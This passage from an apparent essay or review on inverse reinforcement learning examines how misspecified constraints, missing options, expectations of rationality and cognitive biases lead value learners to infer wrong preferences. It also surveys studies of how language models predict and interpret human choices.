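A learner that assumes the pressure has a strength of 1 corrects for only half of it, which resembles incomplete correction in people. A learner that assumes a strength of 3 corrects too much and infers that a neutral woman dislikes the policy, even though she usually praises it.

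A learner that omits the pressure has a constrained-to-free ratio of 1, compared with about 0.5 for the students. A ratio of 1 would be correct only if the assignment had no influence on what people wrote, so on this task the learner would do worse than a student who knew about the assignment. It would do about as well as a student who did not know, but that student would improve if told, whereas the learner could not use the information because it has no variable for the assignment.

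The behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake, because pressure and disposition enter the model only as a sum, so "keen and free" and "neutral and pressed" predict the same 88%. Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 essay on misspecification in IRL, explain why good predictions are weak evidence that a learner has found the right values. They imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her real goal, but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it, could easily be less accurate.

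Observing the same woman with and without the pressure would separate the two explanations, provided that someone records which occasions involved pressure. If half of the occasions were free of pressure but nobody recorded which half, the compliance rate is 69% and the learner estimates her disposition at 0.80. That estimate is closer to the truth, but only because the data include fewer occasions with pressure.

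### A missing option

Some constraints remove an option altogether. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a learner wrongly assumes someone could have taken an action, it may infer that she strongly values not taking it.

Suppose a woman often eats at a restaurant that serves fish, pasta and salad. The learner already has the correct rewards for pasta (1) and salad (0). It starts by treating fish as equally likely to be her favourite (2) or a dish she dislikes (−1). If all three dishes are available, the Boltzmann choice model with β = 1 implies that she would order something other than fish 33% of the time if it were her favourite, and 91% of the time if she disliked it.

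Fish is her favourite, but the kitchen has run out. A learner that models fish as available treats each dinner of pasta or salad as a choice against fish. The probability it assigns to fish being her favourite falls from 0.5 to 0.27 after one dinner, 0.05 after three and less than 0.01 after five. A learner that models the shortage removes fish from the set of options, C. The formula then no longer includes the reward for fish, so the probability stays at 0.5 however many dinners the learner observes.

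An observer cannot always tell which options a person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all she notices, although a cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts. Steinhardt and Evans raise a related difficulty with learning from video. If someone attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, it is debatable whether the blow reveals anything about his values. Software that labels the blow as an action builds in the assumption that it does, and IRL cannot correct the label because it has no data on the mental process behind the blow.

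Freedman and colleagues tested which mistakes about a person's options matter most. They simulated a person who demonstrated the best path available to her across a grid containing lava and a goal. A simulated robot inferred her reward function from that one path using the Boltzmann model, but its list of the paths she could have taken was wrong. The researchers measured regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on this inference instead of the one it would have made with the correct list. Negative regret means the wrong list helped. Each average covers 24 cases.

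| Robot's mistake about the options | Was the best path available to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Omits real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds unavailable options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Omits some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds unavailable options | No | 0.23 |
| Omits some and adds others | No | 2.06 |

When a learner wrongly assumes that an option was available, the mistake does harm if the person wanted that option, but little if they would have rejected it anyway. If the woman in the restaurant disliked fish, a learner that wrongly inferred she had turned it down would still reach the right conclusion.

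The worst results occur when the robot also overlooks the poor options the person really had. Suppose a diner likes pasta less than fish or steak, but the kitchen has only pasta and a stale soup, so she orders the pasta. A learner that thinks she was choosing between fish, steak and pasta infers that she likes pasta best. In the grid, this kind of mistake led the robot to infer that the person was trying to cross as much lava as possible.

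Results varied widely around these averages. The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did, but the largest single loss was 24.7. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving robots a generous list of options, since this makes the worst combination less likely. This is reasonable for a single demonstration when the choice sets are random, as in most of their tests. It is riskier when the same favourite is missing every time, because each new observation adds to the error, as it did with the fish.

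Another test used a more realistic bias, in which the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean the end. The robot also included a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and treated it as one she had rejected. Wrongly including this one path produced a regret of 0.67, almost three times the average for unavailable options in the random tests.

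### Inferring the constraints as well

Designers cannot list every rule and shortage in advance, so some researchers have tried to infer the constraints from behaviour. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the reward function as known and search for the constraints that make the observed behaviour most likely. If C now stands for a set of forbidden places or actions, the probability of a path that C allows is

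P(path | C) = exp(R(path)) / Z(C)

where R(path) is the total reward along the path, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the paths that C allows. Forbidding something that nobody did makes Z smaller and leaves the numerator unchanged, so it makes the observed paths more probable. The best constraint is the one that rules out the most attractive paths without ruling out any that people took. If the learner knows that fish is the woman's favourite, five dinners without it are about 240 times as likely if fish is unavailable as if she could have ordered it.

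If fit to the observed behaviour were the only measure, the best explanation would be that everything nobody did is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time and stopping when the next one improves the fit only slightly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also gives a version that penalises large sets of constraints.

Scobee and Sastry tested their method on 16 volunteers who walked across a room with an obstacle in the middle. The researchers first learned a reward function from people crossing the room without the obstacle, then looked for constraints that would explain the routes people took with it there. The method found the obstacle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three that were free. The walks through the empty room made this possible by showing what people do without the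 constraint.

The method also requires that nobody in the data breaks the constraint, so it cannot detect an instruction that 88% of people follow. It can find walls and strict prohibitions, but not the kind of social pressure that psychologists study.

More recent methods relax some of the other requirements. The method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) learns how a robot moves from demonstrations by experts who obey the constraint, then simulates small changes to those demonstrations that would earn more reward. If an expert did not take a better path nearby, the method treats this as evidence that a constraint forbids that path. It can therefore learn a constraint without any robot having to violate it. In simulated control tasks, it recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods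 that learn from a fixed dataset. But it assumes that the experts' behaviour is locally optimal, so if an expert habitually misses an improvement, the method could infer a constraint that does not exist. Its main version also assumes that the reward is known.

### Why a ban and a dislike can look the same

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that most methods of constraint inference assume a known reward because different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. Without that assumption, the woman who never orders fish may dislike it or may be unable to get it. The stronger the dislike, the harder it is to distinguish from a shortage. If her reward for fish is −1, five dinners without fish are 1.6 times as likely under a shortage as under dislike. If it is −3, they are only 1.07 times as likely.

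*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves a general version of this result. Under mild conditions, a person who maximises reward within a constraint, with some randomness in her choices, behaves exactly like an unconstrained person whose reward function is the same minus a penalty for whatever the constraint limits.

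The simplest example has two actions, with rewards of 0 and 2. With β = 1, a Boltzmann chooser would take the better action 88% of the time, but a rule prevents her from taking it more than 75% of the time, so she takes it 75% of the time. A learner that ignores the rule infers that the two rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.1, instead of 2. It predicts her behaviour perfectly while the rule is in force, but if someone lifts the rule, it will still predict 75% when she returns to 88%.

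A learner that models the rule cannot recover the true difference either. Anyone with a difference of 1.1 or more would be at the limit, so the learner can infer only that the difference is at least 1.1. Modelling a constraint correctly prevents a false conclusion, but it cannot restore information that the constraint removed from the behaviour. The same is true in the fish example, where the correct answer was to stay at 0.5.

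Whether this matters depends on what the learner is for. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) prove in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for broad classes of constraint, inferring a constraint is equivalent to using ordinary IRL to learn a penalty. Their simpler method matched or outperformed more complicated ones on standard control tasks. If a robot only has to behave like the demonstrators in the same environment, it makes no difference whether it treats something as forbidden or as heavily penalized.

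A ban and a dislike can produce the same behavior until the environment changes. Suppose people never cross a lawn, although crossing it would save them two minutes. A learner might infer that crossing is banned, or that people dislike it enough to walk three extra minutes to avoid it. If a new building makes the detour ten minutes longer, people who only dislike crossing will start to do it, while a ban would still stop them. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that learning a correction to the reward takes less data than learning an explicit constraint, but may not keep the robot safe in a new environment. They report that explicitly learned hard constraints do carry over safely.

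A learner can also compare people who want different things. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, simulated walkers who liked grass and others who liked rocks on a six-by-six grid with impassable water. Their method received 20 paths, unlabeled by type of walker. It sorted the paths into groups, estimated each group's tastes, and looked for squares whose removal would make every group's paths more likely. It correctly identified the water as forbidden, because neither group ever went there. It also wrongly marked several ordinary squares as forbidden because no path happened to cross them. Even with more data, the method could mistake a shared dislike for a constraint. If all the walkers hated mud, it would have the same reason to mark mud as forbidden as it had for water.

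### Language models

Text about a person's behaviour usually describes the situation too, so the designer of a language model does not have to list the constraints in advance. The model may still fail to use this information. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) tested this in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, with stories about someone choosing among Chinese, Mexican and Japanese restaurants, any of which might be closed.

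In the main story, the person passes the open Chinese restaurant, walks on until he can see whether the Japanese one is open, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the natural conclusion is that he likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. If it is open, his route suggests no strong preference. GPT-4o chose among 20 hypotheses, each with a starting probability of 5%. When asked directly for the probabilities, it gave the "Japanese first, Chinese second" hypothesis 1.2% if the restaurant was closed and 1.9% if it was open. The closure should have made this hypothesis much more likely, but it made almost no difference. Two other prompting methods, which had the model reason or reflect in several rounds, increased its confidence that he preferred Chinese food, the food he ended up eating.

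Gelpí and colleagues then broke the problem into steps. GPT-4o estimated how likely the person would be to make each possible move under each hypothesis, and a program combined these estimates using Bayes' rule. The probability of the correct hypothesis rose to 48.4% when the restaurant was closed and was 0.3% when it was open. GPT-4o could therefore work out how a closed restaurant affects people's movements, but did not use this when it answered directly. The distracted participants who had memorised a nervous speaker's topics made a similar mistake.

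In a second study, the researchers compared seven language models with an optimal Bayesian model across ten routes. The optimal model assumed that each restaurant had a 95% chance of being open until the person could see it, and that he moved at random 1% of the time. GPT-4o's direct answers correlated at only 0.22 with the optimal model's. Asking it to think step by step raised the correlation to 0.26, and using the inverse planning procedure raised it to 0.94. The other models' direct answers had correlations near or below zero, which the procedure also improved.

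In a test closer to ordinary life, Carol wants to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice's birthday and observes what Alice eats on four occasions. Alice chooses Thai food when she has plenty of options. On two of the other occasions, she is in a small town with only fast food, coffee and donuts, or is ill and needs something plain. Her real favourites included Thai and Indian food. The direct answer gave the two correct hypotheses a combined probability of 4.7%, and gave 62% to the hypotheses that she liked comfort food, cheap food or simple home cooking. Treating what someone eats where nothing else is available as a sign of their tastes is a clear case of correspondence bias. The procedure raised the probability of the two correct hypotheses to 37%.

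These experiments have a clear standard of correctness, which the essay studies lacked. However, they include no human answers to the same stories, so they cannot show whether the models did worse than people. All seven models also date from 2024 or earlier, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

Other studies have tested whether language models generally favour dispositions or situations as explanations. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) had three models explain people's successes and failures by choosing between effort, ability, task difficulty and luck. Aya-Expanse-8B, the smallest, leaned towards difficulty and luck, while Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B relied most on effort. There is no correct explanation for a failed exam when the prompt doesn't include how hard it was, as Raj and colleagues acknowledge. The models also explained the same outcome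 differently depending on the person's apparent gender, nationality, race or religion, which is more troubling because a person's name is not evidence of how hard the exam was.

Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*, report a tendency opposite to correspondence bias. They asked versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma which kind of cause matters more for working out the intent of a social media post. All three gave the writer's goals less weight than the researchers thought they should. In one example, a post during a wildfire offered a link to anyone whose horses needed shelter. Llama 3 classified the post as a request for help, but correctly classified it as an offer when instructed to consider the user's goal. The mistake may be due more to the words "need" and "shelter" than to any preference for situational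 explanations.

The restaurant stories keep a person's behaviour the same while adding or removing a constraint. Neither of these two studies does this, so neither can show how much a model discounts for the constraint.

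## Expecting other people to choose rationally

An observer who fully accounts for orders, rules and unavailable options can still misread a free choice by misjudging how well people choose. Several experiments suggest that people expect others to choose more rationally than those others actually do. An observer can therefore mistake a careless or fearful choice for a considered preference.

The evidence comes from tasks in which people either infer what someone likes from what she chose or predict what she will choose.

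### Inferring tastes from a single choice

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing a choice that an imaginary person had made. Half of the students saw choices among up to five bags of candy and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for one candy, X. The strongest evidence came from someone who took a bag containing only X and left a bag containing A, B, C and D. Someone who took X, A, B and C and left a bag containing only D revealed little, because she may simply have wanted more candy. The other students saw electric shocks in place of candy and judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

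The researchers compared these rankings with an inverse planning model, which added up the value of the items in each bag and used the Boltzmann formula to infer the value of X. They did not adjust the model to fit the students' answers. Its ranking correlated with the students' average ranking at 0.98 for candy and at 0.90 or 0.93 for shocks, depending on how the model compared the cards. The shock results were less uniform, and a rule based on a single feature of the choice described 21 of 39 students better than the model did, although the best feature varied among students.

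These correlations do not show how rational the students thought people were, because a model in which everyone always takes the best option predicts nearly the same ranking. Jern and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which 30 people compared pairs of choices that would be equally informative if nobody ever made a mistake. In some pairs, one person had made a choice once and another had made the same choice several times. Participants thought the repeated choice was better evidence of a preference, so they did not expect people always to choose perfectly. No one could check whether the participants' inferences were correct, because the choosers were imaginary and had no real tastes.

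### Predicting what others will do

*Predicting Behavior from the World* (Johnson and Rips, 2014) provides clearer evidence of a mistake. In one of its stories, Angie wants her shrub to produce red flowers and is choosing among three fertilisers, which work 70%, 50% and 10% of the time. Participants knew these figures, but some read that Angie did not. She should then be equally likely to choose any of the three, yet these participants thought she was most likely to choose the best one. The difference between their ratings of the best and middle fertilisers was modest (d = 0.43), compared with 2.06 when Angie knew the figures.

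Participants rated Angie about as likely to choose the worst fertiliser as the middle one. If they had forgotten that she lacked their knowledge, they should have expected her to avoid the worst one. Johnson and Rips suggest that people sometimes identify the action that would work best and expect others to take it, without considering what those people know. De Freitas and Johnson (2018), in *Optimality Bias in Moral Judgment*, found that participants also had more difficulty explaining suboptimal choices and assigned more blame for them.

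Across four studies of gambles, *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk* (Faro and Rottenstreich, 2006) found that people predicted others would be closer to risk neutral, meaning guided only by the average payoff, than they were. Participants substantially underestimated how much others avoided risk in some gambles, and also underestimated how much they sought it in others. Some of this may be sensible caution, since a forecaster who is unsure whether people will seek or avoid risk should guess nearer the middle.

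People make systematic mistakes about others' gambles, but not always by expecting too much rationality. Hsee and Weber (1997) found that participants expected others to seek more risk than they did themselves, for both gains and losses. The effect persisted when accurate predictions earned money, but disappeared when the other person was vivid rather than abstract. People often seek risk to avoid a loss, so expecting others to seek even more would move predictions away from risk neutrality. *People's perception of others' risk preferences* also reports considerable variation between individuals.

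### A language model on both tasks

Liu and colleagues gave five language models, all from 2024 or earlier, both kinds of task. For the prediction task, they used 9,831 choices between two gambles, each of which at least 15 people had already made. Their sample item offers $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, so both options average $5. If the prize were $12, the gamble would have the higher average, but many people would still take the certain $5.

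For models reasoning step by step, the table compares their predictions with what people chose and with the rule of always taking the higher average payoff.

| | Correlation with highest average payoff | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
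| People's actual choices | 0.48 | – |

Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions correlated at only 0.28 with the rule and 0.48 with people's choices. Reasoning therefore made its predictions somewhat more accurate, but mainly made them follow the rule more closely. The predictions made with reasoning still matched people's choices better than the rule did. When GPT-4o departed from the rule, it tended to do so in the same direction as people, but it departed far too rarely.

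The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. It described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages a calculation of average payoffs. In a smaller test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of a monkey. The correlation between its predictions and the rule fell to 0.87, while their correlation with human choices rose to 0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 when the prompt specified a man or woman of a certain age. GPT-4o could evidently represent a less rational chooser.

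Average payoff is also a narrow standard of rationality. Someone who prefers a certain $5 to a 50% chance of $12 may be acting consistently on a stable dislike of risk. The results show that GPT-4o greatly overestimated how much people care about average payoffs, which is an error whether or not people's choices are irrational.

For the inference task, Liu and colleagues had the models compare the 47 choices from the candy and shock experiment two at a time. In a sample item, one person chose a bag containing only a black candy over a bag with a red, a brown, a yellow and a blue one. Another person took the only bag available, which contained a black candy and three others. The model had to say which choice more strongly suggested a liking for black candies. The answer is the first, because the second person had no alternative. GPT-4o's candy ranking, produced with step-by-step reasoning,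 had a correlation of 0.97 with human observers. For shocks, the correlation was 0.87.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models, like humans, expect other people to act rationally. They acknowledge that they had no data on how well people predict others' choices in the same gambles, so they cannot tell whether GPT-4o predicted those choices worse than people would have.

### Why agreement with human judges is weak evidence

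Two observers can produce the same ranking even if they differ greatly in how consistent they think people are. Suppose each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to the person choosing, and the prior probability that candy X is worth 2 is 0.4. Jern and colleagues work through this example with β, the consistency parameter in the Boltzmann formula, set to 1. The table adds an observer who assumes β = 5 and shows each observer's probability that X is worth 2.

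| Choice observed | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| X and A, over X and B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| X and A, over B | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| X, over A | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| X, over A or B | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Both observers rank the four choices in the same order, so the rankings correlate perfectly. But the first expects someone to take a candy worth 2 over a candy worth 1 only 73% of the time, and the second expects it 99%. If the first is right, the second is badly wrong about how people act and too confident about what they like. A test that compared only the rankings would not detect either mistake.

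Asking for exact strengths of preference would reveal this difference, but agreement with human judges would still be a limited measure of accuracy. Suppose a model's inferences correlate at 0.97 with those of human judges. If the judges' inferences correlate at 0.9 with the truth, the model's correlation with the truth must be between 0.77 and 0.98. If the judges' correlation is only 0.5, the model's must be between 0.27 and 0.70. High agreement means the model is roughly as accurate as the judges, which is reassuring only if separate evidence shows that the judges are accurate.

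This is a practical problem because, as Liu and colleagues point out, many comparisons of language models with people rely on human judgements of how similar they are. Judges who expect too much rationality will find an overly rational model realistic. Liu and colleagues propose treating agreement with human expectations and agreement with human behaviour as separate aims, and training a separate model for each. A value learner that interprets what people do needs an accurate model of their behaviour, even if its conclusions surprise the people who check them.

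### When people do allow for mistakes

In some tasks, people readily recognise that someone has made a mistake. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed 18 participants animations of a character trying to reach one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors that opened with single-use keys. In one animation, the character wanted the red gem but used its key on the first door without collecting the two other keys it needed. Participants identified the red gem as the goal as soon as the door opened, although they could see that the character would never reach it. A Boltzmann model instead assigned less probability to the red gem and more to the yellow one, the only gem still within reach.

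In another experiment, 27 participants watched a character stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When the character spelled "paer", they recognised a misspelling of "pear". The Boltzmann model gave a higher probability to words such as "reap", which took fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Alanqary and colleagues reproduced most of these judgements with a model in which the character could temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, planned only a limited number of steps ahead, and occasionally carried out the wrong action. The model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87 in the gem puzzle, where it did not need confused goals, and at 0.86 with the blocks. The Boltzmann model worked well for small, quickly corrected slips, but not for misspellings or plans that failed permanently. A value learner built on the Boltzmann model would do worse than people in those cases.

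Mistakes are easy to spot in these animations because the observer can see both the locked gem and the missing keys. The observer has no such visible evidence when someone gives too much weight to a small chance of winning. People may therefore allow for lapses of attention and foresight while overlooking less visible departures from a simple rule of choice. Alanqary and colleagues leave open which other human limitations observers understand.

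Expecting rationality may also be a good default. Chater and Oaksford (2000) argue that people take everyday rationality for granted and call it common sense, although it involves making the right decisions in complex situations. Johnson and Rips give the example of a driver who changes lanes expecting the driver beside him to leave enough space. His life depends on such predictions, and they keep proving right. When an observer knows that people make mistakes, but not in which direction, the best single guess is often that they will take the most sensible action. The guess becomes an error when the observer is too sure of it, or when people reliably depart from it in a known direction, as they do with many gambles.

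### Newer models

Most later studies examine what language models choose for themselves, which is only indirect evidence of what they expect people to choose. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the models' own choices were similar to the choices they expected from people. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step and chose for itself, its choices correlated at 0.93 with those that had the highest average payoff.

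Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, show the same tendency. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 language models with 360 people on variations of three pairs of gambles. The choices of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of between 0.86 and 1 with always choosing the gamble with the highest average payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. The figure for people was probably so low because the researchers had selected gambles on which people depart furthest from maximising average payoff. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference between reasoning and conversational models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also reports that models default to maximising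 expected gains when they reason before answering.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a more mixed pattern in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. On questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six questions, compared with one of six for the older Claude 2. On questions about beliefs, which have a correct statistical answer, larger and more advanced models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the study does not test whether the trend towards human-like preferences holds for reasoning models.

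Newer models still choose irrationally in some settings. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between standard and premium versions of products. When cues presented a purchase as a treat or an upgrade rather than as routine, the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version. Such cues shift people's choices in the same direction. Neither larger model size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect. So a model may calculate carefully when a question states the odds and still be easily swayed by cues when it doesn't.

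Studies of how well models simulate people offer little evidence that reasoning solves the problem. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), turning on reasoning in GPT-5.2 did not meaningfully improve its simulation of where people first click on a screen. *OmniSimulator* (2026) reports little or no consistent benefit from reasoning when Qwen3 models simulated users from their past behaviour. The models often gave generic justifications instead of reconstructing the user's state of mind.

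Games test expectations about others more directly, because the best move depends on what other players do. In a beauty contest game, each player names a number, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two thirds. If all players are perfectly rational and expect the same of one another, they choose the lowest number allowed. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) cites research in which language models came closer to this solution than the people in the original experiments. Against those people, a player who chose the lowest number would usually lose. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that more than 200 human participants systematically outperformed popular language models in a Colonel Blotto tournament, where players must anticipate how opponents will divide their forces among several battlefields.

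Some differences between language models and people cannot be explained by the models being too rational. In a public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund, and the selfishly rational choice is to contribute nothing. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that people's contributions fell as the game went on, while the language models' contributions stayed level or rose, so the models moved less towards the selfishly rational choice than people did.

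None of these studies repeats the prediction task with the gambles, so they do not settle whether the newer models still expect people to follow average payoffs too closely. A direct test would have a current model and a group of people predict choices between the same gambles, then compare both sets of predictions with what other people chose.

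## Systematic mistakes read as preferences

An IRL method that allows only for random slips has to attribute a regular mistake to the reward function, so it infers that the person wanted the result. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict her behaviour well and still fail to identify what she values.

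### A snack shop on the way to lunch

Suppose a man walking to a café for a healthy lunch passes a snack shop. The lunch is worth 10 to him and a snack is worth 6, but he gives too much weight to whatever he can have immediately. A common model of this bias is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay in minutes and k is the strength of the bias. Suppose k is 1, the snack shop is three minutes from his home, and the café is one minute further on.

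| Where he decides | Value of the snack | Value of the lunch |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 6 / 4 = 1.5 | 10 / 5 = 2 |
| Outside the snack shop | 6 / 1 = 6 | 10 / 2 = 5 |

He sets out for the café, but outside the snack shop he prefers the snack by 1 unit. If he follows the Boltzmann choice model with β = 1, he goes in on 73% of his walks.

A learner that uses the Boltzmann model without discounting has to attribute this to his rewards. If he goes in on 73 of 100 walks, it estimates that a snack is worth ln(73/27), or about 1 unit, more to him than the lunch, when the lunch is actually worth 4 units more. As with the woman under pressure to praise a policy, more data would make the learner more confident in the wrong estimate.

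Random slips do not have this effect. A woman with the same tastes but no discounting would still enter the snack shop on about 2% of her walks. The learner's model allows for such slips, so it correctly infers that she values the lunch 4 units more than the snack. If it wrongly assumed β = 2, it would infer a gap of only 2 units, but it would still infer that she prefers the lunch. For the man, it would infer the wrong preference at every positive value of β.

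### Adding the bias to the model

Evans and his co-authors gave the learner a model of people that includes such biases. Each modeled person has a reward for each outcome, beliefs about the world, a discount rate k and some random noise. She may be naive or sophisticated about her own impatience. A naive person expects her future self to value things as she does now, while a sophisticated person correctly predicts that she will give in to nearby temptations. The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer all of these unknowns together.

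They tested it on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started. The learner therefore infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them as she passed the shop. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop.

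In another test, a person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A learner without a model of impatience inferred that she preferred doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise.

People's judgements of the same maps were broadly similar. When 120 participants had already seen the person choose the café twice, they gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Of the 50 participants who saw the three trips, 54% thought she preferred the café. With a reported margin of error of 7 percentage points, this could be an even split, but participants clearly did not just count her choices. Without background information, participants more often suggested that Alice didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop or preferred the other branch. Evans and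 colleagues treated agreement with human judges as evidence that the learner was right, and called finding a better standard a priority for further work.

The man in the snack shop example is harder to interpret, because he passes the shop whichever meal he wants. Someone who observes him only outside the shop cannot tell whether he strongly prefers snacks or is biased towards immediate pleasure. Suppose that on other days he has to order from home, and the food arrives after the same delays as before. If he is biased, he should order the lunch 62% of the time, compared with 27% if he has a stable preference for snacks by 1 unit. If he orders the lunch on six days out of ten, the evidence favours the bias by about 11 to 1.

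Yet this does not show that the lunch is what he really wants. He might have one set of tastes when he plans and another when he can smell the food, and act rationally on both. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, reports a similar example from Owain Evans. Someone promises to clean the house, then gets a last-minute invitation to a party and can't resist. They may go because of a bias, or because they value living for the moment. A learner that treats undiscounted rewards as the person's real preferences assumes an answer before it sees any behaviour.

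### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The person's policy, π, specifies what he would do in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with his behaviour if p(R) = π.

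Every reward function R belongs to some planner-reward pair compatible with the person's policy π, because R can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π. Watching the person in more situations does not rule out any reward function, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows everything the person would do.

Suppose the man always gives in outside the snack shop. The table shows five compatible explanations.

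| Planner | Rewards | What this implies about the man |
|---|---|---|
| Gives too much weight to immediate pleasure | Lunch 10, snack 6 | He prefers the lunch but gives in |
| Rational | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants exactly what he does |
| Anti-rational: picks the worst option | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He always does what he least wants |
| Indifferent: ignores rewards | 0 for everything | He has no preferences |
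| Reverses the sign of every reward, then acts like the first planner | Lunch −10, snack −6 | He dislikes both and dislikes the lunch more |

These explanations predict the same behaviour but imply very different ways of helping him. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a machine does on his behalf, it cannot rule out a regret (loss of reward) at least half as large as the maximum possible.

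Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the rational, anti-rational and indifferent ones, because they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that can produce a description of something. A program can work out the man's behaviour from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the rewards, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations are close to that limit, since each can be built from a description of the behaviour with a few extra instructions.

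The true explanation is probably much more complicated, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and individuals change their minds when they hear an argument. Reversing the signs of both the rewards and the planner's response to them adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so choosing the simplest explanation cannot even distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

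### What the theorem leaves open

Two parts of this argument are less secure than the theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but what makes a language reasonable is an open question. They also give only informal arguments for their conjecture that the true explanation is far from the simplest. The problem with reversed signs does not depend on this conjecture, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the true one, however complicated the true one is.

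The theorem also covers only behaviour, so other kinds of evidence might help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, and want the money. Or she may have judged from Bob's confidence that she will probably lose, and want to flatter him by letting him win. Her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites. An observer who saw how she reached the decision could tell the two cases apart, provided they knew which parts of her reasoning represented the cards and which represented Bob's confidence.

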